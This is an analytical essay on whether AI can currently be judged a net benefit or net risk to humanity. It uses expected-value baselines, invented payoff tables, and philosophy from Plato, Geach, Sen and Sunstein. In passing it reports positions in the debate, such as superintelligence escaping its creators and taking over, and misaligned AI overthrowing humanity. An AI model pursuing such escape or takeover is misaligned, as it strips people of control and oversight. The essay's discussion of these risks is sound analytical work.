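# Can We Judge Today Whether AI Is a Net Risk or a Net Benefit to Humanity?

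## What a verdict on AI's net effect has to contain

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers machine systems that learn from data and produce predictions, text, images, decisions or actions. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether AI will leave humanity better or worse off than some alternative would. A *net verdict* is a judgement on that question that takes everything into account. Three recent answers show how widely verdicts differ.

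*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind, a leading AI company, plans to avoid the worst harms from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match skilled people across most intellectual work. The company says it believes AGI's benefits outweigh its risks, "provided appropriate precautionary measures are taken".

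Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, respectively the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give the opposite answer in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The title omits the conditions on their claim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by their MIRI colleagues Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), quotes the book as predicting extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques and understanding remotely like today's.

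The UN panel's July 2026 report goes through AI's benefits and harms field by field but never adds them up. UN News' *AI explained* (2026) summarized the panel's position, in the news service's own words, as "neither inherently good nor bad", with the effect depending on what governments, companies and societies choose. The panel itself describes the benefits of general-purpose AI as real but conditional on policy and institutions, while the harms fall on specific populations.

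### The sum behind the verdict

A *benefit* makes someone better off in some respect than they otherwise would have been, and a *harm* makes someone worse off. Both definitions compare what happens with an alternative, called the *baseline*. A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian harms that pedestrian, but whether self-driving cars do harm overall depends on how many people the human drivers they replace would have killed.

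*Risk* is the chance of a harm taken together with its size. The gravest risk in this debate is *existential catastrophe*: human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. To compare prospects that might turn out in several ways, people use *expected value*. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, so that an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 4 has an expected value of 3. A net verdict then has this general form:

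**net value = expected value with AI − expected value under the baseline**

Written out, with *p* for the probabilities of outcomes *a* in the world with AI, *q* for the probabilities of outcomes *b* under the baseline, and *v* for the value of an outcome, it is

net value = Σ *p*(*a*) × *v*(*a*) − Σ *q*(*b*) × *v*(*b*).

The familiar phrase "the benefits outweigh the risks" fits this form badly, because a risk includes a probability and a benefit, as people usually use the word, does not. Comparing the full value of a hoped-for cure with a catastrophe discounted for being unlikely biases the comparison in AI's favour, and it is just as easy to bias it the other way.

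To fill in the formula a person has to settle five things:

- which AI, and which decision about it
- the baseline
- whose interests count, and until when
- the probabilities
- the *evaluative standard*, a rule for saying which of two outcomes is better (and, for a full sum, by how much)

### What the three answers leave open

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind do specify which AI they mean. They consider "Exceptional AGI", which matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence, so both groups could be right: AGI could be worth having, and superintelligence built with today's methods could still kill everyone. In practice, though, the two are hard to separate. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI which automates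 research would speed up its own improvement in a runaway loop. Scher and colleagues want governments to halt development before any system can automate AI research, for much the same reason. A government that adopted their proposal would probably forbid the system that DeepMind is planning for.

The UN panel's subject is broader. It deals mainly with the general-purpose systems that companies are now deploying at scale. The General Assembly restricted it to civilian matters, so any total from the panel would have left out military AI. The panel also has no decision to weigh, since its mandate is to inform policy without recommending any.

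On the question of whose interests count, Shah and colleagues refer to humanity and to living standards across the world, but they give no date at which to stop counting benefits and harms. Yudkowsky and Soares can be brief here because extinction would affect everyone alive and everyone who might have come later. The panel looks closely at who gains and who loses, and reports that many harms fall disproportionately on people who are already disadvantaged, but it doesn't say how to weigh one group's loss against another's gain.

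Even in a small case, whether AI looks like a benefit can depend on when we stop counting its effects. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot improved their performance in mathematics practice by 48% relative to students without AI, but underperformed when researchers assessed them later.

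DeepMind's researchers attach no probability to catastrophe and, more importantly, none to their own condition being met. They describe their plan as a roadmap with many open problems, leave governance out of its scope, and point out that if one developer installs safeguards and others do not, an attacker can switch to the less secure system. A reader could accept the conditional claim and still expect AGI to be a net loss, because they doubt that everyone who needs to take precautions will.

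Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, treat disaster as close to certain under current methods. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. A critical review in Lawfare replies that the extinction claim depends on three questions the book does not settle: how hard it is to align an AI (get it to pursue the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The MIRI case for a halt does not need near-certainty, however, because Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. That premise is much easier to defend, but it makes the rest of the comparison matter more. Almost any alternative that avoids a nearly certain disaster looks better, but at 10% the answer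 depends on what the alternative is.

The UN panel does not assign odds to the different futures. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs it, said at the UN launch briefing on 1 July 2026 that many scenarios remain plausible, from a plateau in AI capabilities to a rapid acceleration. He said he was agnostic about which would come true.

Finally, a verdict needs an evaluative standard. Shah and colleagues list some benefits, including higher living standards, deeper knowledge and lower barriers to innovation. They do not say how much of these would make up for a given chance of severe harm, and they leave the threshold for "severe" to society, "guided by its collective risk tolerance and conceptualisation of harm". Yudkowsky and Soares hardly need a standard, because survival is better than extinction by almost any measure.

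The panel deliberately does not set the standard. It calls its analysis "balanced", meaning that it evaluates data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism. Two people could both follow this rule for handling evidence and still disagree about whether a gain in health makes up for a loss of privacy. Bengio said at the briefing that truth and preferences are different kinds of objects and that mixing them distorts the truth, so the panel gathers evidence and leaves governments to discuss what people want. That seems a sensible division of labour, but it means the panel could fill every gap it lists in its evidence (such as those on productivity, jobs, the misuse of biology and the environment) and still not have a net verdict.

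### How the baseline can change the sign

Shah and colleagues observe that never building AGI would prevent its harms, but they reject that course because the world would give up massive benefits. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject it, writing in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on their book's website, that they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They object to rushing. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people kept using current AI. Scher and colleagues concede that this has drawbacks, including lost beneficial capabilities, some new opportunities for authoritarian rule and a burden on industry and financial markets. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to compare building soon with never building or with building later.

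An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a company can build a powerful system now, with a 10% chance of existential catastrophe and success otherwise. If catastrophe is worth 0 and success now is worth 100, the expected value of building now is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. We can compare this value with three baselines.

| Baseline | Expected value of the baseline | Net value of building now |
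|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds the system, and life goes on at a value of 60 | 60 | +30 |
| Everyone waits ten years; success is then worth 95, and the risk is 2% | 0.98 × 95 = 93.1 | −3.1 |
| The company abstains, and a less careful rival builds now with a 15% risk | 0.85 × 100 = 85 | +5 |

The system, its risk and the scale of value are the same in every row. Two people may agree on all three and still disagree about whether the system is a net benefit or a net harm.

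In the middle row, waiting comes out ahead only if ten years of safety work bring the risk below about 5.3%, the point at which 95 × (1 − risk) equals 90. Two such people should therefore argue about how much that work would reduce the risk, because an estimate of today's risk alone is not enough to decide between building now and waiting.

The last row is there because the baseline depends on who is deciding. A company that holds back does not by itself stop others from building the technology. Shah and colleagues note that restraint may accomplish little if an incautious developer races ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would likely last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. If the risk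 is 95% for whoever builds, building now is worth only 5, far less than never building. But a company gains nothing by abstaining if a rival is certain to go ahead at the same risk. It makes sense, then, that the MIRI proposal calls for a halt in all countries.

People can also dispute the value of the baseline. The table sets it at 60, on the assumption that life without the system is fairly good. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, not like Russian roulette. He counts only people who already exist, and a dangerous operation can be worth having for a patient who will die without it. In the invented example, building now beats never building as long as the risk is below 40%. If the value of never building falls from 60 to 20, that limit rises to 80%.

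### Three questions that people run together

"Is AI good for humanity?" can mean at least three things. The first is whether AI has done more good than harm so far. Researchers can in principle count the outcomes, because they have already happened, but they still have to estimate what would have happened without AI.

A verdict can be a forecast of whether AI will do more good than harm over its whole course. That requires estimating the probabilities of events with no precedent and predicting what people will decide along the way. UN News's summary of the panel is about this kind of verdict, since anyone forecasting AI's effect must also predict choices nobody has made yet if the effect depends on them.

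The question can also be about a next step, such as training a larger model, releasing it, or putting a diagnostic tool into clinics. This is the narrowest of the three questions, and usually the only one anyone can act on. Answering it means comparing the options open to one decision-maker at one time, so whatever is the same under every option can be ignored.

The same person can answer these questions differently. Someone may think AI has been good so far but that the next step would be a disaster. The MIRI proposal, which keeps current AI and stops the advance towards superintelligence, would suit them. Someone else may expect AI as a whole to end badly and still approve of particular uses. A pessimist about superintelligence has no reason to oppose, for example, the use of AI in India to screen for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The UN panel reports that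 AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people there, within a care network that already provided follow-up treatment.

Reading an answer to one question as an answer to another is also a mistake. "AGI would be better than no AGI, given precautions" is a conditional forecast that compares building AGI with never building it. By itself, it doesn't support building AGI this decade rather than next, because that is a question about a step, and the baseline is building AGI later.

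### Two approaches

Proponents of the *definition-first* approach hold that no net verdict is possible until someone has rigorously defined good and bad outcomes, because without a standard for judging them there are no values to add up.

The *measurement-first* approach starts from harms researchers can count and capabilities they can test, and sets the definition aside. Its supporters expect people to agree well enough about deaths, fraud or help with building a weapon to assess AI on that evidence, even if they never agree on a complete account of what is good.

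## The argument that good and bad must be defined first

Taken crudely, the definition-first claim says that nobody can rank any two outcomes without first defining good and bad. That is hard to believe, since nobody needs a definition of the good to prefer a safe landing to a plane crash. A careful defender grants such easy cases and argues only about comparisons that involve many things at once:

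1. A net verdict says that a world with AI is better or worse overall than a baseline.
2. The two worlds differ in many ways. Each has gains and losses that the other lacks, of different kinds and for different people.
3. When two outcomes differ like this, nobody can know which is better overall without a rigorous and well-supported definition of good and bad outcomes.
4. No definition so far is both rigorous and well supported. Informed people who have thought hard about the matter still disagree.
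5. Therefore nobody can know at present whether AI is a net benefit or a net harm.

"Rigorous" here means exact enough that everyone who applies the definition correctly gets the same ranking. The conclusion follows from the premises. The argument depends mostly on the premise that people need a definition to know how mixed outcomes compare.

### Who has made the argument

Niko Movich came close to this argument in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good. Movich was replying to Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher who divides AI's dangers into misuse, accidents and structural risks, in which the harm comes from the system as a whole. Movich thinks this scheme presupposes a purpose for AI that nobody has publicly stated. Movich compares deploying AI without a goal to shaking an unstable substance to find out whether it explodes, calls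 this "probing risk", and argues that it makes the dangers harder to map "because we cannot identify what a good outcome looks like".

"Harder to map" is a weaker conclusion than "impossible to judge". Movich also confuses the purpose of a thing with a standard for judging its effects. A volcanic eruption has no purpose, but people living below the volcano can still tell whether it has made them worse off.

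A longer exchange took place on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, criticized discussing only one scenario, in which an AGI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. Sotala also argues in the post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that AI could lead to disaster by many separate routes. A sceptical commenter objected that if "AI risk" means the risk of an outcome that conflicts with human morality, and there is no consistent morality to discover, then "it's hard to say anything concrete about AI risk". The commenter asked for a definition that does not depend on morality.

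Sotala agreed that there is no unique, consistent morality and admitted to having no rigorous criteria for success, but could still recognize some futures as horrifying and others as fantastic on seeing them. That works for extreme futures, but it helps much less with a future in which AI cures most diseases and most people lose their political influence, because people may react to it differently or have no clear reaction.

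Another commenter took a middle position, arguing that people have to define bad outcomes to talk about risk, though not necessarily in moral terms. Anyone can stipulate that extinction counts as a bad outcome and then ask how likely it is. That is enough for a statement about risk, but judging whether AI is a net risk or a net benefit also requires valuing the other possible outcomes.

Some researchers want AI itself to be defined first. In *An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Chassang, Thomsen and colleagues (2021) regret that the more than 90 organizations that had proposed ethical principles generally did so without first settling which programs and devices the principles cover. They expect a shared classification to make it easier to weigh benefits against risks. They concede that the work could take a long time and even "seems unfeasible", but call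 it necessary for keeping harmful technologies off the market.

None of these people puts forward the whole argument. Each supplies a part of it, and the parts rest on different complaints.

### Four complaints about "good" and "bad"

People who say that good and bad outcomes are undefined may mean that the words are vague, that people disagree about moral theory, that gains and losses have no common unit, or that an AI needs an exact objective.

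Good and bad are indeed vague terms. According to *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a paper on the harms of forecasting, almost everyone agrees that intelligent machines should avoid harming people, but defining harm is harder. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) gives the example of one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to let humanity come to harm through inaction. That could mean that a robot must not cause harm by doing nothing, or that it must never fail to help. The same ambiguity affects any decision to delay AI. If a government holds back a system that would have found new drugs, some people will say that the government has harmed patients, and others that it has only failed to help them.

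"Good" is no clearer. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) describes data scientists applying the label "social good" to projects with conflicting political aims. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) quotes a philosopher who calls "harm" a "Frankensteinian jumble" and says more coherent concepts should replace it.

Vagueness has a simple remedy, however, which is to stipulate a meaning. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) contains a formal definition of what it is for an AI system to benefit someone. Suppose *S* is the set of options open to a person before using the system, and *S′* the set afterwards. The system improves the person's options if

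for every *b* in *S* there is some *b′* in *S′* such that *w*(*b′*) ⪰ *w*(*b*),

where *w* scores each option and ⪰ means "is at least as good as". In words, for everything the person could do before, there is now something at least as good. The definition then separates weak benefits, which may be trivial, from meaningful ones, which improve the basic capabilities everyone is entitled to or help people pursue their own plan of life.

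This definition is exact, but people can still disagree with it. It implies that an AI would improve a person's set of options by replacing them all with a single better one. People who value choice for its own sake would reject the definition for that reason, even though they understood it. The vagueness of ordinary words is therefore at most a reason to delay judgment, since anyone can pick a precise meaning and say that AI is a net benefit in that sense.

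The lack of an agreed moral theory, which troubled the sceptic on LessWrong, is harder to remedy. But it prevents a verdict only where the competing theories rank the outcomes differently. People who disagree about whether justice matters more than welfare still agree that a famine is bad. We can find out whether the theories lead to different verdicts on AI by making the same calculation under several moral standards.

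Someone with clear definitions and a settled moral theory might still be unable to add up the good and the bad. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, a dialogue about 2,400 years old, Socrates remarks that people settle disagreements about number by arithmetic, about size by measuring, and about weight with scales. They have no such procedure for the just and the unjust or the good and the bad, so those are the disagreements that make them enemies. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) describes a modern version of the problem. Summing the harm to each individual is the obvious way to find an action's total harm, but it assumes that one person's harm of 1 counts the same as another's. European legislators needed such quantities too, because the proposal for the EU's AI Act called for classing certain systems as high-risk according to both the severity and the probability of the possible harm.

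The best support for the definition-first argument is that mixed outcomes are hard to compare without a common unit. But a comparison doesn't always need one. If one outcome is better for everyone in every respect, we can rank it higher without knowing how much privacy a year of life is worth. A ranking that leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked may still rank the two we need to compare.

The complaint about exact objectives comes from engineering. A machine that relentlessly pursues a written goal may sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out, so builders who can't say exactly what people want may build one that does something terrible. Sotala raised this worry right after admitting to having no criteria for success. Sotala reasoned that if people can recognize a good future only when they see it, it seems hard to avoid the horrifying ones without grounding AIs in human values, so that they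 would react to an imagined future as people do.

The difficulty of defining good and bad is a problem for someone building a system, but judging a system is a different task. Anyone can see that a bridge has fallen down without having the specification an engineer needs to build one. Even builders can manage to some extent without a written definition. Developers train language models partly by repeatedly asking people which of two answers is better.

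The difficulty of stating an objective affects a net verdict because a bad outcome is more likely if builders cannot specify what they want. Anyone who argues this has already judged that outcome to be bad, so they can't consistently claim that nobody can judge outcomes until good and bad are defined.

### How loosely AI guidelines use the terms

Between about 2016 and 2019, companies, governments and professional bodies published many ethical guidelines for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of them and recorded which principles each one contained. They found beneficence, the promotion of good, in 41, but observed that it was rarely defined. The few guidelines that were more specific listed quite different things, including human flourishing, peace and happiness, economic prosperity and the augmentation of the human senses.

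The guidelines differed just as much on who should benefit. Companies tended to mention their customers, while other guidelines listed society, humanity, "all sentient creatures" or the planet. Jobin and colleagues point out that the result of comparing risks and benefits depends on whose well-being the comparison is meant to serve.

The guidelines were more specific about harm than about benefit. Sixty of the 84 included the principle of avoiding harm, which mostly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. Two of those three are still open to interpretation, but all of them give an investigator something to look for. The guidelines give little indication of where to start in assessing the benefits.

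Later reviews point the same way, though less directly. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten reviews of AI ethics principles published between 2018 and 2024. Of the seven published after 2019, only one, a 2024 review of 93 articles on ethics-based auditing of AI, lists beneficence among its leading principles. Transparency, privacy, accountability and fairness appear far more often. One of the other six isn't evidence either way, because its reviewers looked only for four principles chosen in advance, which did not include beneficence.

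The largest of these reviews, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), covered 200 guidelines and identified 17 recurring principles. According to Architecture & Governance's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus Over the Ethical Use of AI* (2023), most of the guidelines proposed no practical way to apply their principles.

*The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) is the one apparent exception. It counts well-being among 11 "global" principles and reports finding it in guidelines from Europe, Asia, Africa, Oceania and both Americas. The difference comes partly from how reviewers group words. When Papademas and colleagues put humanity, beneficence and sustainability under one heading, that heading was also among the seven most frequent in their comparison. Beneficence is a loose term if reviewers can choose whether to merge it with sustainability.

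The reviews support only limited conclusions. Counts of principles measure how often guidelines mention them, and only Jobin's team comments on how often guidelines define them. The documents also come from a narrow group of issuers. The United States and the United Kingdom produced more than a third of the 84, and no African or South American country produced any on its own. Above all, a company's statement of principles is a poor place to look for moral philosophy. The reviews are good evidence that the public debate lacks a shared definition, which is a premise of the definition-first argument, but not that a definition is impossible or that judgement has to wait for one.

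### Plato, Geach and the priority of definition

The idea that knowledge has to wait for a definition is at least as old as Plato's *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro is prosecuting his father over the death of a labourer who had killed a servant. The father tied the labourer up, threw him into a ditch and sent to Athens to ask what to do, but the man died of cold and hunger before the answer came. Euthyphro is certain that the prosecution is pious. Socrates asks him what makes all pious acts pious, because he wants a standard for judging any action. Euthyphro offers several definitions, and Socrates finds fault with each.

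In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates whether people acquire virtue through teaching or in some other way. Socrates answers that he doesn't know what virtue is, and so cannot know what qualities it has, just as someone who knew nothing of Meno could not tell whether he was rich. Meno then asks how Socrates can look for virtue if he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it.

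Peter Geach, a British philosopher, turned this into an accusation in 1966. Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes the two propositions that Geach attributed to Plato's Socrates:

- To know that you are applying a term correctly, you must be able to give a general criterion for what it applies to.
- It is no use trying to arrive at the meaning of a term by giving examples.

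If people cannot identify examples until they have a definition, and cannot use examples to find one, they have no way to begin. Geach called this reasoning the "Socratic fallacy" and replied that people know many things without being able to define the words they use to state them. He added that a set of examples may be more useful than a formal definition.

The crude form of the definition-first claim fails for this reason. If people could not judge any outcome before defining good and bad, they could not settle on a definition either, because they test proposed definitions against outcomes they already recognize as good or bad. For example, if a definition implied that a painful plague was an improvement, that would count against the definition.

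Plato scholars disagree about whether Socrates made the mistake. Gregory Vlastos and John Beversluis argued that he does not hold the principle in the earlier dialogues, and others have pointed out that he uses examples himself. In *Laches*, he grants that soldiers who stand their ground show courage, and asks what they have in common with other brave people. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith read him as saying that a person needs a definition to judge in general which things are beautiful or pious, but may know some particular cases without one. Wolfsdorf rejects these defences. In *Hippias Major*, an imaginary critic abuses Socrates for calling anything beautiful when he can't say what the beautiful is, and Wolfsdorf takes that to rule out even the easy cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* finds no text that unequivocally assigns the principle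 to Socrates. It suggests a charitable reading, close to Brickhouse and Smith's, in which only expert knowledge requires definitions.

In *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, Prior (1998) argues that Plato does put definition first, but that this is harmless. On Prior's reading, Plato has a very demanding idea of knowledge, in which a person who knows a thing must be able to explain it. Without a definition, we can't know in this sense that an example is genuine, but we can still use the example to look for a definition.

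Two of these readings give the definition-first argument a better premise than the one Geach attacked, though a premise isn't true just because Plato held it. If knowledge requires explanation, as on Prior's reading, the argument may well be sound, but it then shows only that nobody can fully explain why AI is a net benefit or a net harm. That conclusion is much less worrying because it leaves room for well-founded opinion, which people rely on for most important decisions.

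Brickhouse and Smith's reading is more useful to a defender of the argument because it separates clear cases from hard ones. A net verdict on AI looks like a hard case, closer to the death in the ditch than to an ordinary murder. The careful version of the argument therefore covers only mixed outcomes.

Geach conceded that a discussion is "bound to be abortive" if people agree on neither examples nor a criterion, because they don't even know whether they mean the same thing. They can look for a criterion if they agree on examples, or test examples if they agree on a criterion. We therefore have to ask whether people who argue about AI agree on any examples.

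People who disagree about AI still agree that some outcomes would be bad. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, and the DeepMind researchers, who hope to avoid such harms, both regard extinction as a disaster. Neither side argues that cheap fraud or a new pandemic would be welcome. Socrates notices something similar about the law courts, where nobody argues that the guilty should go unpunished and the quarrel is over who did what. Much of the quarrel about AI is likewise over what will happen.

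### The comparison with medicine

Plato's standard example of expertise is medicine. Its aim is health, which a doctor should ideally be able to explain. Yet doctors compare treatments successfully without a finished definition of health. In the 1940s, British researchers showed that streptomycin saved the lives of people with tuberculosis by giving it to some patients and not to others and then comparing the deaths. They did not have to settle what health is first. The World Health Organization defined it in the same decade as complete physical, mental and social well-being, and people have argued about that definition ever since.

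Researchers could run clinical trials without first defining health because a trial measures an *endpoint*, a particular result such as death, stroke or pain that they choose beforehand, rather than health itself. To know that a drug is better than no drug for a given illness, they only need to know that fewer deaths are better than more and that nothing else in the comparison is bad enough to outweigh the difference.

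A defender of the definition-first claim can reasonably reply that medicine manages without a definition of health because doctors, patients and regulators already agree on which outcomes to measure, and that people debating AI do not. The guidelines that Jobin's team collected differ even on whether AI should serve customers, humanity or the planet. A medical trial also concerns one illness, one group of patients and a fixed period, whereas a net verdict on AI covers everything AI affects.

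The defender can add that endpoints conflict in medicine too, as when chemotherapy prolongs a patient's life but makes it miserable. Doctors resolve this by asking the patient to weigh the extra months against the sickness, not by finding a better definition. With AI, the gains and losses often fall on different people, so there is no single person to ask.

I think this reply succeeds against a net verdict on mixed outcomes, but not against every judgement about AI.

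Many particular uses of AI have outcomes that people can measure as well as those in a clinical trial. For example, a clinic can compare an AI system that screens for eye disease with its previous practice by counting how many patients go blind under each.

The reply also fails when the benefits far outweigh the harms, or the reverse. Hardly anyone doubts that vaccines have left humanity better off, and people didn't need to define the good to reach that opinion. The benefits are so much larger than the harms that any sensible way of weighing them gives the same answer. AI would be just as easy to judge if it caused extinction, or if it brought great gains to almost everyone with little harm. The premise that the world with AI and its baseline are mixed is therefore partly a prediction about what AI will do, and a definition cannot establish it.

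The claim holds for mixed cases, where AI makes some people richer and others less free, or saves lives now at some risk to people later. Facts and probabilities alone don't decide those cases, so anyone who judges one should state the standard they used. That standard has to be exact enough to decide the comparison, which requires far less than a complete definition of good and bad.

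## Which outcomes can be ranked without a full definition

An incomplete standard can still be enough to rank two outcomes. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen makes the best-known argument for this in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Political philosophers such as John Rawls had tried to describe a perfectly just society, but Sen argues that people don't need such a description to judge whether a reform would make their society more just.

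Being told that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world doesn't help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dali. Ranking the two by their closeness to the *Mona Lisa* would not work either, because they differ from it in several ways at once, and because a thing can resemble the best without being good. Sen imagines a drinker who prefers red wine to white but would take either over a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is. People campaigned against slavery without first agreeing on what a perfectly just society would look like.

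Kamm (2011), in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, points out that Sen does without a theory of the ideal and also declines to pursue an ideal in practice. These positions are separate, so a person can hope for an ideal future with AI and still compare two imperfect futures without describing the ideal one.

On its own, though, the argument refutes only the demand for a description of the ideal. openDemocracy's *Amartya Sen and idea of justice* recounts a similar analogy, in which we can find out whether Kilimanjaro or Mount McKinley is taller without knowing that Everest is taller than both. But we do need to know what height is. Under the definition-first claim, we likewise need a standard for comparing outcomes, not a description of a perfect one.

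Sen's better argument against it concerns the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Critics condemned the invasion because it lacked the agreement of the United Nations, because the invaders were badly informed about Iraq's weapons, because the American public had heard false claims about Iraq and the 11 September attacks, or because of the violence it was likely to cause. These reasons come from different ideas about what matters in politics. But if every sound standard condemns the invasion, we can call it a mistake without deciding how much each standard counts.

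Sen's reasoning suggests a general rule. Take a set of standards, and say that

*x* ranks at least as high as *y* if and only if every standard in the set ranks *x* at least as high as *y*.

When the standards conflict over two outcomes, the rule leaves that pair unranked. A ranking that may have such gaps is a *partial ordering*.

Sen expects some outcomes to remain unranked even after careful and impartial discussion. In one of his examples, three children quarrel over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is too poor to have any other toys, and Carla made it. Each has a serious argument that an impartial outsider could accept, and Sen doubts anyone can show that one of these arguments must always take priority.

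The rule depends heavily on which standards are in the set. Adding even one standard that counts suffering as good would leave almost nothing ranked. Sen excludes such a standard by admitting only reasons that survive critical scrutiny, but people can dispute which reasons survive. For example, supporters of the Iraq war could argue that removing a brutal dictator should count as such a reason. Sen mentions this reason but dismisses it because many other countries had brutal dictators too.

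### Agreeing on a case without agreeing on the reasons

A person can apply Sen's rule alone, but the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes something similar among people who disagree. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observes that participants in legal disputes try to agree on the result of a case, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

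People who disagree about moral theory can still agree on a rule for AI. Three people may want to stop a chatbot from teaching its users to make nerve gas, one because of the likely deaths, another because nobody has a right to such help, and the third because a decent company would refuse to give it.

Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, adds that people can agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about what it covers. The AI guidelines that endorse "beneficence" without defining it are agreements of this kind. They help people found an institution or sign a declaration, but to rank outcomes, people have to agree on particular cases.

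Sunstein opened the lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* with a passage from John Stuart Mill. Mill thought happiness too complex to aim at directly, and noticed that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary ends. Health, safety and freedom from hunger are obvious candidates. Such agreement lets a divided society act, and Sunstein values it partly because it lets people show each other respect. But it does not prove that they are right, since whole societies have agreed on slavery. To claim that one outcome really is better, people must also meet Sen's condition that their reasons survive scrutiny.

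### Four outcomes and three standards

We can try the procedure on AI with four invented outcomes:

- extinction, in which every human being dies
- the present world, continuing much as it is
- prosperity without control, in which everyone is rich and healthy but AI systems make all the large decisions and people cannot take that power back
- prosperity with control, in which everyone is just as rich and healthy and people still govern themselves

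Suppose we rank outcomes by three standards. *Welfare* is human health, comfort and happiness. The *preferences* standard ranks one outcome above another if nearly everyone alive today would choose it. *Autonomy* is the extent to which people direct their own lives and societies. We also have to assume that most lives today are worth living, and that people who have lost control can still choose how to spend their days.

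| Outcomes compared | Better for welfare | Better by preferences | Better for autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present world / extinction | Present world | Present world | Present world | Present world is better |
| Prosperity without control / extinction | Prosperity | Prosperity | Prosperity | Prosperity is better |
| Prosperity with control / extinction | Prosperity | Prosperity | Prosperity | Prosperity is better |
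| Prosperity with control / present world | Prosperity | Prosperity | Prosperity | Prosperity is better |
| Prosperity with control / prosperity without it | Equal | With control | With control | With control is better |
| Prosperity without control / present world | Prosperity | People are divided | Present world | Open |

Only the last of the six comparisons depends on how someone weighs welfare against autonomy. A patient with an incurable disease might give up political power for a cure, while a healthy person who cares about self-government might refuse. This is the comparison people are most likely to face without noticing, because a society could hand over its decisions a few at a time in return for better medicine and higher incomes.

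The gap wouldn't matter if people could be sure of reaching prosperity with control, which ranks above everything else. Sen, in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, which is not worse than any other. If prosperity with control is out of reach, the present world and prosperity without control are both maximal and neither is optimal. Sen thinks a person can reasonably choose a maximal option even when none is optimal.

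A ranking of outcomes is not yet a ranking of gambles, and developing AI is a gamble. All three standards place the present world somewhere between extinction and prosperity with control, but they may place it at different heights. Let extinction be worth 0, prosperity with control 1 and the present world *p*. A project that ends in extinction with probability *r*, and otherwise in prosperity with control, has an expected value of 1 − *r*, so it is better than the present world if

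*r* < 1 − *p*.

Suppose *p* is 0.6 for welfare, 0.8 for preferences and 0.9 for autonomy. The highest acceptable risks are then 40%, 20% and 10%. The project passes by every standard if the risk is below 10% and fails by every standard if it is above 40%. Between 10% and 40%, the verdict depends on the standard. People who use different standards can still agree that a lower risk of extinction is better, other things being equal, even if they disagree about how much risk to accept.

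### A research agenda that leaves out the good

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) relies on that kind of agreement to plan research. It examines how each of 29 directions in AI research might help humanity to survive. Critch and Krueger chose extinction from among the possible global catastrophes for its "relative concreteness, and agreeability".

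They deliberately avoid the debate about what makes AI "beneficial". Proving that an AI benefits humanity would first require settling what that means, and they write that people's preferences are "ill-defined, plastic, and not in universal agreement". But they also observe that, on any broadly agreeable definition of benefit, an AI that benefits all of humanity should preserve humanity's ability to avoid extinction. By the logic of a partial ordering, if every acceptable definition would include survival, researchers can start working on survival before they have chosen a definition.

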